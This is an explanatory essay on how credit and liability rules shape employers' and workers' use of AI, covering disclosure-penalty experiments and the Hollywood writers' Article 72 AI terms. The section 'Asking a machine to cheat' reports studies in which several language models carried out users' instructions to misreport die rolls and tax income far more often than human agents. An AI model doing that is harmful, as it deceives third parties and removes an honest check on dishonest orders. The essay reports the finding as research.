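# How Rules on Authorship, Inventorship and Liability Affect the Use of AI

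## How rules on credit and blame change the choice to use AI

Rules on authorship, inventorship and liability determine whose name goes on a piece of work, who earns money from it, and who is responsible if it causes harm. A film studio that needs a script can hire a writer, but under the screenwriters' contract it then owes that writer a fee, a screen credit and later payments, for instance when the film gets a sequel. If the studio has an AI system write the draft instead, it owes the AI nothing. So the studio may prefer the AI draft even when a person would have written a better script for the same money.

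The people who wrote rules on credit and blame mostly had human workers in mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, point out that copyright law, patent law and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) all assume that someone can trace a creative work or a harmful act to a human. A *credit rule* determines whom an institution names as author, inventor or performer, and what pay or rights come with the name. A *liability rule* determines who pays or faces punishment when work causes harm. Either can be a statute, a union contract, a journal policy or an office custom. The legal scholar Catherine Fisk (2006), in *Credit Where It's Due*, found that American law leaves most questions of credit to custom.

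### Why institutions have these rules

Credit is part of the reward for work. Fisk describes how Kodak, which claimed the rights to its employees' inventions, began in 1913 to pay front-line workers for useful suggestions and to publish lists of the suggestions and awards. Du Pont also had a bonus scheme. Some employees complained about the size of the bonuses, but others seemed to care more that superiors in the laboratory took credit for their subordinates' work. *Valuing Attribution and Publication in Intellectual Property* (Sprigman, 2012) tried to measure the value of credit by comparing how photographers valued a chance at a large cash reward with how they valued seeing their image in a major publication with a credit. According to Techdirt's *How Important Is Attribution In Copyright Issues?* (2012), they accepted significantly less money in return for the credit, and the effect was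 much stronger among professionals. The comparison combines the value of being named with the value of the publicity, but the two are hard to separate for a working photographer.

Credit also helps other people judge ability. An employer can test a typist in a few minutes but can't test a software designer that way, so employers rely on a record of credited work instead, and people work hard to build one even on a fixed wage. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) explains that adding a signal to a pay scheme helps only if the employer can learn something more from it about what the worker did. A credited script meets that condition when the credited writer wrote it. If AI may have written it, a producer can learn much less from it about the writer.

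Someone who could lose a licence or a lawsuit also has a good reason to check a document before it goes out. Fisk notes that early copyright regulation named authors so that the authorities could prosecute them for heresy, sedition or libel. Engineers, doctors and lawyers now face a milder form of this accountability. They must certify certain work, and licensing bodies discipline them if it falls below standard. Liability rules create the same pressure through the threat of financial loss.

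### The employer's choice

An employer's gain from using AI in place of a person has four parts:

gain = change in the value of the output + saving in production cost + saving in sums owed to credited people + saving in expected blame

Expected blame is the chance of harm × the size of the loss × the share of that loss the employer bears. The change in value includes any legal rights the employer loses. Under the human authorship requirement, for example, copyright protects only what a person created, so rivals may be free to copy an AI draft. The rules affect only the lost rights, the sums owed and the employer's share of the loss, while the rest of the formula depends on the technology and the market.

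Here is the studio's choice with invented numbers, in thousands of dollars. The AI script is slightly worse, costs slightly more to produce, including editors' repairs, and carries a higher risk of a lawsuit, say over a passage copied from a novel. Any such lawsuit causes a loss of 2,000. The studio expects to bear all of it if its own writer is at fault, but only half if it can blame the AI.

| | Person | AI | Studio's gain from AI |
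|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the script | 1,000 | 960 | −40 |
| Legal rights lost | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Production cost, including the writer's time | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| Owed because of the credit | 150 | 0 | +150 |
| Expected blame | 2% × 2,000 × 100% = 40 | 3% × 2,000 × 50% = 30 | +10 |
| **Net** | **710** | **800** | **+90** |

The studio picks AI and comes out 90 ahead. Without the rules the picture reverses: the script is worth 40 less, costs 10 more, and raises the expected loss from lawsuits by 20, so AI is 70 worse for everyone taken together. The writer goes without 150, and other people absorb 30 of expected harm. (Rivals gain the 20 in rights that the studio loses, if they copy freely.)

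In this example, the studio chooses AI almost entirely because of the credit rule. If it owed the 150 however it produced the draft, using AI would leave it 60 worse off, and it would hire the writer. Making the studio bear the whole loss from a lawsuit would only cut its gain from 90 to 60, so it would still use AI. Rules can also favor the writer. If an AI draft cost the studio more than 110 in lost rights, it would hire the writer. A credit can also benefit the employer. In Fisk's example, a novel sells better with John Grisham's name on the cover, and those extra sales should count toward the value of the output.

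The share of damages a defendant pays can vary widely on the same facts, depending on the liability rule. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own portion, so the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Some states bar victims from recovering anything once their own fault passes a threshold. Under the strictest version, contributory negligence, 1% is enough, and both defendants pay nothing. A company that deploys AI therefore faces very different incentives under each rule, even for the same conduct.

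### The worker's choice

A worker who has used AI must decide whether to mention it. Let R be the reward if the AI's part stays hidden, D the reward if the worker discloses it, F the penalty if someone finds out, and q the chance of that happening. A worker who hides the AI gets R with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q. Concealment therefore pays when (1 − q)R − qF is greater than D, which rearranges to

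q < (R − D)/(R + F)

With R = 100, D = 70 and F = 200, the threshold is 30/300, or 10%. A worker who thinks the chance of discovery is below 10% does better by keeping quiet.

The gap between R and D is the disclosure penalty, the loss of trust, pay or standing that follows when people say they used AI. If D falls to 40, the threshold doubles to 20%. If F rises to 500 and D stays at 70, the threshold drops to 5%. If both changes happen together, the threshold remains at 10%. An institution that more than doubles its penalty for hiding AI use may therefore leave the threshold unchanged if its members also come to think less of colleagues who admit to using it.

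Penalties are a weak deterrent when detection is poor. At a 1% chance of discovery, F would have to exceed 2,900, or 29 times the reward, to make hiding AI use worse than disclosing it. If disclosure reduced the worker's payoff by only 5 instead of 30, a penalty of just over 400 would be enough. Where an institution can raise D, doing so looks much easier than imposing such large penalties. But it can't order people to respect AI-assisted work, and sometimes they have good reason to mark it down.

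A low D also changes who uses AI. Someone who works without AI earns R but spends more effort. At D = 70, an honest worker will use AI only if it saves effort worth more than 30. A worker who is willing to hide it, and who puts the chance of discovery at 5%, expects to lose only 15 and will use AI if it saves effort worth more than that, so honest workers stop using AI first. This assumes that workers weigh only the expected payoff. Many people dislike lying or risk, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

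Research publishing roughly fits the pattern. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI use is widespread, but only one to two percent of work discloses it in the fields where disclosure has been measured. The paper's explanation is that disclosure burdens the individual researcher while benefiting the research system as a whole. It recommends mandatory, standardised and verifiable disclosure. Verifiability is the requirement that matters in the formula, because a duty to disclose that nobody can check leaves q unchanged.

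### Three responses and what they do to checking

Employers and workers can respond to these incentives by credit stripping, concealment or blame shifting.

Credit stripping means using AI for work so that a person who would have earned credit, pay or rights gets less or nothing. In the example above, it is worth 150 to the studio. It also removes the person who had the strongest reason to get the work right. The studio can pay someone else to read the AI draft, but that reader gets no film credit or sequel payments.

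Concealment means hiding AI's part in work to keep full credit for it. Because the work still carries a person's name, it looks as though a person has thought it through. An editor or supervisor who doesn't know about the AI has no reason to look for the mistakes that AI systems tend to make, such as invented references. The worker can't easily ask a colleague to check the AI's portion without revealing that they used it. Castellacci and colleagues add that, over time, hiring and grant committees can no longer infer from past work what a candidate will be able to do later.

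Blame shifting means using AI to reduce the blame for harm that falls on the person or organisation that chose to use it. It weakens the incentive to take care even when everyone is honest about the AI. Suppose the studio could pay 25 for a legal review that cuts the chance of a lawsuit over the AI script from 3% to 1%. The review would reduce the total expected loss by 40, which is more than it costs. But the studio bears only half the loss, so it would save only 20 and skips the review.

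If the law does not allow an AI system to be blamed, it seems unsafe to assume that the blame will shift to the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system itself, and 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division among the other three. Between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI now put some of that blame on the victim or the user, depending on how the shift is calculated. The participants were online volunteers reading short scenarios, so real juries might decide differently. A human operator may also be blamed for the failure of an automated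 system that they had little control over, a problem known as the moral crumple zone.

### When nobody can tell who did what

A philosophical argument gives blame shifting some respectability. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the building's operator never told it to wait. Matthias calls such cases,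 where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, the *responsibility gap*. He thinks adding a human checker does not close the gap, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every decision.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts those who reply into fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it, and a group in between who propose various repairs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues for tracing harm back to human decisions. Someone can be responsible for an output they didn't intend if their deliberate choices made that kind of output a foreseeable risk. The law already reasons this way when a child or a domestic animal causes harm. This seems the stronger reply for questions about incentives. Matthias concentrates on the moment the lift goes wrong, but somebody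 chose earlier to install it. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That excuse has some force for a ninety-floor tower but very little for a studio that could have hired a writer.

Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach that covers both credit and blame. Where nobody can separate the human part of the work from the AI's, they would treat the two as equivalent, give ownership to the person who directed the work, and handle harm through strict or no-fault liability. That person would have much less reason to hide the use of AI, since they would keep the rights either way. But the approach might make credit stripping worse. If the studio kept full copyright in its AI draft, its gain in the example would rise from 90 to 110.

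Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) considers teams in which everyone can see the total output but nobody can see who worked hard. Suppose three partners split their income equally. At the efficient level of effort, the last dollar of output takes a dollar's worth of work. A partner who skips that work saves a dollar's worth of effort and loses only 33 cents of income. To deter this, each partner would have to lose a full dollar whenever output fell by a dollar, and all three would have to lose it because nobody knows who slacked. The penalties would then total three dollars, though output fell by only one. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that no way of dividing the whole output among the members solves this problem. The solution is to pay each member a fixed sum if the team hits its target and nothing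 if it falls short, and to let an outsider keep the money that isn't paid out. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that even this can fail when members are averse to risk.

An AI system takes no share of a team's pay, which leaves more of the reward for the people, but penalties don't deter it. When a team uses one, a good result no longer shows that any of the people did much, and a bad result could be the fault of the model, the person who prompted it or the person who approved the work. Holmström's arithmetic also applies to damages. If an AI vendor, an employer and a reviewer split a single loss, each bears only part of it and so spends too little on preventing it, unless a court can see which of them was careless. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, which would at least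 make each careless party liable for the whole loss.

The same questions apply in every field where these rules operate, from film contracts and patents to driverless cars. What does the rule require, and which of the three responses does it reward? What have people done in practice? Who then still has both a reason to check the work and enough control to fix it?

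## Experiments on credit, blame and cheating when people use AI

Whether a worker admits to using AI, and whether a manager can get away with blaming it, depends on how other people react. Since 2023, researchers have measured these reactions in experiments, mostly by describing a worker to volunteers and varying whether the worker used AI.

### Less credit for good results, but no less blame for bad ones

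Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people can earn blame without trying, but not credit. Someone who does harm through recklessness or negligence deserves blame even if they didn't intend it. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person has to put in effort, show some talent or sacrifice something. A language model removes much of the need for effort and talent, but its user can still be careless. So a student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit if it is good, while a columnist who publishes the model's false claims can deserve full blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this asymmetry to lead to "achievement gaps", where work turns out well but no human worker can claim credit for it.

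Their argument is about what people deserve, so even if it is right, applying it could create bad incentives. They also recommend that publishers require authors to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to submit their prompts. This is partly so that whoever vets a text knows when to take extra care, and partly so that authors who put in little effort get less credit. An author who follows such a rule therefore loses credit for giving reviewers useful information.

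Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. In one version, Robin wrote the post using information from the internet. In another, a standard model such as ChatGPT produced it from a few short prompts. In the third, Robin used a personalised model with extra training on Robin's past writing. The post then either helped many people or did harm through disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

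The table gives the change in the average rating compared with writing the post manually. Asterisks mark the statistically significant differences.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

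A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore. Participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

The American and Chinese results for the standard model fit the asymmetry well, since credit fell and blame didn't clearly change. British participants treated AI users worse than the theory predicts. They gave Robin less credit for success with the standard model and more blame for failure with either model, which gives a worker even more reason to keep quiet about using AI. The personalised model doesn't fit a simple asymmetry either, because Robin got nearly as much credit with it as for writing manually. Some participants explained that the output was based on Robin's earlier work. Chinese participants distinguished less between the models, giving Robin only 5 points more credit for the personalised one,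 a difference that could be chance. They also assigned about 5 points more blame, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it.

Robin is careless in every version of the story. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," which is a natural reaction to someone who barely read the post. We can't infer from it how people would judge a doctor or engineer who checked an AI draft properly and still missed a subtle mistake. That case is more important for any profession that relies on sign-off, a named person's formal approval of work.

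### The disclosure penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how admitting to AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

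Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to people seeing AI use as less legitimate, meaning outside the accepted way of doing the job. According to their journal's summary (OBHDP, 2025), the penalty appears whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Institutions therefore can't count on a disclosure rule to protect honest people by making everyone disclose. Such a rule might still help in the long run if it makes AI use look normal.

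Colleagues and employers react in much the same way. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in more detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those in the AI group expected others to find them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to disclose what they had used. In the second, 1,215 people rated fictional employees. They judged those who got help from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help from a colleague or no help at all, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

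In the third experiment, 1,718 people chose between job candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to pick non-users, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it. The last experiment, with 1,006 people, found no penalty for using AI when the job was a digital task that suited it, such as sending personalised emails. Participants rated AI users as a slightly better fit for that job.

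People also offer less pay to workers who use AI. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 people. In one, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement. They offered $33 on average if the designer was going to use AI and $47 if they heard nothing about AI, although the designer expected to need about an hour in both cases. In another, getting help lowered the offer only when the help came from AI. Participants offered $49 to a designer who worked alone, $54 to one who worked with a second designer and $35 to one who used AI.

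An experiment with real money had a similar result. Kim and colleagues showed each of 505 participants one social media post by a real gig worker and asked them to set a bonus of up to $5. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the worker had used AI. Those participants gave $2.28 on average, 30% less than the $3.27 the others gave. Because the groups were random, worse posts can't explain the gap. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

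In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers to imagine writing a document with either a colleague or an AI system. The workers gave the AI less authorship credit than the colleague for the same contribution. A writer may therefore feel that the AI did less than a colleague would have done, while the client feels that the writer did less than usual. The writer could then think it fair not to mention the AI. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Draxler and co-authors, in which people writing postcards were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's, even though they didn't consider themselves authors of the AI's text.

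It isn't clear how long the penalty will last. Findings by Reif and colleagues suggest that it should shrink as more people use AI, but Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among frequent users. Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that using AI for practical work such as coding drew much less criticism than using it for social tasks, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some disclosures don't cause a transparency dilemma. In competitive workplaces, though, people give less help to colleagues who work with AI, according to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026). *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) points out that using AI tools reveals less about a person as the tools become standard, and that coworkers also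 respond to the quality of the AI-assisted work.

### Being found out

Schilke and Reimann found that people who use AI lose the most trust when someone else reveals it, for example with a detector. They lose less if they disclose it themselves, but they can still benefit from hiding it if discovery is unlikely enough.

An experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) allows rough estimates for that choice. People were first paid to count emojis in five pictures, with a bonus of £1 for getting all five right. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer. A second group of 491 people then received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to destroy the first group's bonuses, though they gained nothing by doing so. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of bonus.

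Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to the model. When they knew someone had used the model on every picture, they destroyed 36% on average. The median was 20%, so a minority who destroyed large shares accounted for much of the total. When participants could rely only on what people reported about their own use, they destroyed 32% of the bonus for those who reported using the model every time and 11.5% for those who reported never using it.

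Someone who used the model on every picture kept about 68 pence by admitting it and could have kept about 88 by denying it. Even if discovery meant losing the whole bonus, lying would earn more on average if the chance of discovery was below about 23%. Nobody in the experiment exposed a liar, so the 36% measures the reaction to visible use of the model, not to lying about it.

Niszczota and Grützner also stress that honest non-users suffer because observers doubt them, but this seems overstated. People who said they hadn't used the model lost more than people whom observers could see hadn't used it, but the difference was less than 2 pence.

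### Asking a machine to cheat

AI can also make it easier to get dishonest work done. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants see ten rolls of a die and report the results, earning one cent per dot. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

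In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Sets the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Program with training examples | Picks one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
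| Program with a general goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a two. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to state a lie and can tell themselves that the program chose the method. The 15% figure should be read with care, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A participant who moved it one notch toward profit counted as a partial cheat, though some may have seen that as a reasonable compromise. But vague targets work the same way in real organisations, where a manager can ask for better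 numbers without asking anyone to falsify them.

Vague instructions also affect liability, because a profit target proves very little about intent, whereas a written order to misreport is strong evidence of it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing and had been marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". If liability depends on what a manager knew or intended, an organisation has a reason to give its AI systems broad goals and avoid looking closely at how they meet them. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A court that can obtain the settings and prompts may learn more from them than it could about an unrecorded conversation.

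Ordinary written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They didn't ask the model to cheat significantly more often than the human agent. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many of the human agents, however, refused and reported honestly, even though they earned more for following instructions.

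The researchers found the same pattern in a tax game, where participants earned money and had to declare it, and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game.

A warning reduced the models' compliance, but how much depended on its wording and position. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll game. Ending the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, but someone would have to write a separate ban for every kind of task. All four models are now several generations old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. This doesn't affect the results on explicit rules and vague goals, because those studies used simple programs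 and measured what people asked for.

An employee who refuses a dishonest order acts as a check on the person who gave it. If an AI system takes over that employee's work and follows such orders, the organisation loses that check, even if its managers are no more dishonest than before.

### Passing blame to people and to machines

People delegated decisions to other people to avoid blame long before they could delegate to AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) in which participants could appoint an agent to decide how much money to share with a stranger. They tended to choose the agents who gave the least, and recipients ended up with less. In *Shifting the Blame*, by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), participants could choose a fair or an unfair split of money or delegate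 the choice to someone else, and others could then punish. Delegating an unfair choice shifted much of the punishment away from the person who delegated it, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive to delegate.

In that experiment, the task was delegated to a person, who could be punished. A machine can't be, so the blame could fall back on the person who delegated or on nobody. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If that holds more widely, delegating to AI protects people from blame better than delegating to a subordinate.

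In other experiments, using AI protected people less from blame. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, studied people who received advice and then decided for themselves. Observers punished selfish choices less when the advice had been selfish, and punished them equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person. However, they held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's. Robin, who published the blog post, also got no clear relief from blame by using AI.

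One possible explanation is that blame depends on who takes the final step. Robin chose to publish, and the people in the advice experiment made the decision themselves, but people who hand a decision to a machine don't take the last step. If so, a rule that requires a named person to approve AI work would keep the blame on that person, even if they lacked the time or knowledge to check it. That would help whoever set up the process and could put the approver in a moral crumple zone. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

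*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But the same paper cites work by Cohn and co-authors in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. An organisation that uses AI to receive expense claims or safety reports might therefore get less honest ones.

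### Small stakes and real institutions

These experiments isolate causes well. When two groups see the same post and only one is told about AI, the difference in pay must come from what they were told. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how large the effects are in the workplace. A participant in the die-roll study could gain 25 cents by cheating, while a screenwriter who loses a credit may lose years of income. Larger sums increase both the temptation to lie and the fear of getting caught, so it's hard to guess whether people would cheat more or less. The die-roll task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging on public transport.

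Most participants were also judging strangers. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work. Kim and colleagues tested a similar case by having participants imagine a four-year history with the same designer. This didn't reduce the pay cut, but an imagined history is a poor substitute for a real one.

Institutions also limit how far people can act on their opinions. In another study by Kim and colleagues, 281 people set a bonus for a web designer. Some read that the company usually paid $100 for such work, and others read that the designer's contract promised $100. Believing that the designer deserved less credit for using AI accounted for about $27 of the pay cut in the first group and $17 in the second. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a contract protects AI users only partly when a manager can still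 decide what to pay. Formal rules can also be harsher than public opinion. Participants who read about Robin took off between 12 and 25 points for a standard model, whereas a legal test of authorship can deny protection altogether.

The best evidence from a real labour market is a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay, based on an HR specialist's evaluation. When the specialist could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

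The workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same AI-assisted task. Hearing that the specialist also knew about their strong record on Upwork made no difference. Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later rehired workers and had them rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on the other worker's accuracy. An employer that makes AI use visible may therefore reduce concealment but also get worse work, unless it can convince people that evaluators won't penalise them for using AI.

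## Hollywood contracts: AI drafts, rewrite fees and synthetic performers

When employers in the experiments could set pay, they offered less to people who used AI. Film studios have less freedom, because their contracts with the Hollywood unions fix minimum fees and define who counts as a writer or a performer. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, won rules on AI after a strike in 2023 and added to them in 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also went on strike in 2023 and got stricter terms on AI performers in 2026. Both unions tried, in different ways, to stop studios from saving money by using AI in place of people.

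### What the first writer earns

The WGA's contract sets a minimum fee for each kind of writing job. For a film that costs at least $5 million, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) puts an original screenplay at $126,899 in the year from May 2026. The writer gets $92,305 of that for the first draft and $34,594 for the second. (These are the rates without a treatment, a prose version of the story that studios sometimes order first.)

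Existing work that a company gives a writer to work from, such as a novel, counts as assigned material. The minimum then falls by $23,077 to $103,822, and the difference is in effect the writer's pay for making up the story.

Later writers earn much less than the first writer. A rewrite, which makes significant changes to the plot or the relationships between characters, costs at least $46,152. A polish, which changes only dialogue, narration or action, costs at least $23,077. The memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) signed with the studios added a minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", defined as replacing all or substantially all of an assigned screenplay. The higher minimum applies only if the writer's contract uses that term.

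A company that pays the first writer 225% of the minimum or less for a first draft must also hire that writer for a rewrite, so a writer paid $92,305 for the draft earns at least $138,457 for both. The company pays another 27.75% of these fees into the union's pension, health and parental leave funds.

A screen credit can be worth more than the writing fee. Credited writers share residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a film after its run in cinemas. The rate for television, streaming and online rental is 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts. If those receipts are $20 million, the credited writers share $240,000. They also share $12,500 for the right to publish the script. A writer with a story credit can also qualify for separated rights, such as sequel payments and publication rights. If writers disagree about who deserves credit, a guild committee reads the drafts and any source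 material and makes the final decision.

### An AI draft and a cheap rewrite

In 2023, writers feared that a studio would generate a draft with AI and hire a writer only to fix it. If the AI draft counted as an existing screenplay, the writer would get a rewrite fee, even if the job took as long as writing a new script. The Authors Guild also described concern in television that companies would use AI to cut writing staffs drastically or replace them.

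The table shows what a studio would save at the 2026 minimums by hiring someone to revise an AI draft, if no special rule applied.

| Job given to the writer | Minimum fee | Saving compared with a first draft ($92,305) | Saving compared with both drafts ($126,899) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-one rewrite | $57,500 | $34,805 | $69,399 |
| Rewrite | $46,152 | $46,153 | $80,747 |
| Polish | $23,077 | $69,228 | $103,822 |

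The minimum fee for an ordinary rewrite is the best guide to what writers feared, because the minimum for a page-one rewrite didn't exist in 2023 and a studio can still avoid it by leaving that term out of the contract. A studio that replaced both drafts with an AI draft and an ordinary rewrite would save about $103,000, including payments to the union's funds.

That is only about 2% of a $5 million budget. But studios also order scripts that they never film, and they can't withhold payment just because they dislike the result, so the saving would recur across projects. The same amount could be most of a year's income for the writer.

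Credit rules would add to the studio's gain. A rewriter who changed too little to earn a credit would get no residuals, and an AI system can't receive them, so the $240,000 in the example might go to nobody. A rewriter who did earn a screenplay credit could still lose the story credit, and the separated rights that come with it, because of the AI draft.

### Article 72

The WGA responded with Article 72 of the 2023 contract. The article has seven paragraphs, A to G, and *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints it in full.

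Paragraph A defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content. The definition excludes older tools, such as those used in visual effects. Under paragraph B, an AI system is not a writer because it is not a person, and its text is not "literary material", the contract's term for the written work it covers.

Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose that AI produced the text. The text isn't assigned material, so the company can't use it to pay the writer a lower rewrite fee. It isn't source material either, so it can't reduce the writer's credit. The company also can't use it to deny the writer separated rights.

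In an example from the memorandum that the WGA (2023) agreed with the studios, a company gives Writer A an AI screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay A the minimum for a screenplay plus a supplement for working without assigned material. At 2026 rates, these appear to be the $103,822 and $23,077 in the schedule, which together equal the price of an original screenplay. If the company later asks Writer B to revise A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite fee, and A's script counts when the guild decides on credit. The WGA tells members on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that a writer who receives an AI screenplay "would be treated as the first writer".

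Television works the same way. If a company supplies an AI-generated story for an hour-long prime-time episode, it owes the writer $47,460 for story and script, rather than the $31,225 it would owe for the script alone.

Paragraphs D and E cover writers' own use of AI. A company can't require a writer to use a program that generates script text, but it can require one that checks for plagiarism. Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the result then counts as their own literary material and earns them full pay and credit. The company can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright.

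Paragraph F leaves open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. Paragraph G requires each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of AI.

Companies can still give writers AI text to work from, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. But a studio now owes the same $126,899 whether the writer starts from an AI draft or a blank page, so it gains only if the AI draft leads to a better script or a faster one. The script also still has a credited human writer, whose residuals and reputation depend on how good it is. This seems better than a ban, which would have prevented the useful AI drafts too.

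Article 72 protects only the minimum fee, though. Suppose a sought-after writer charges $500,000 for an original screenplay. A studio could generate a draft, pay a newcomer $126,899 to rework it, and save more than $370,000 without breaking the rule. Studios could always hire newcomers, but a good AI draft makes the newcomer's script less risky. So Article 72 probably helps writers near the bottom of the pay scale more than those near the top.

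### Ways around the rule

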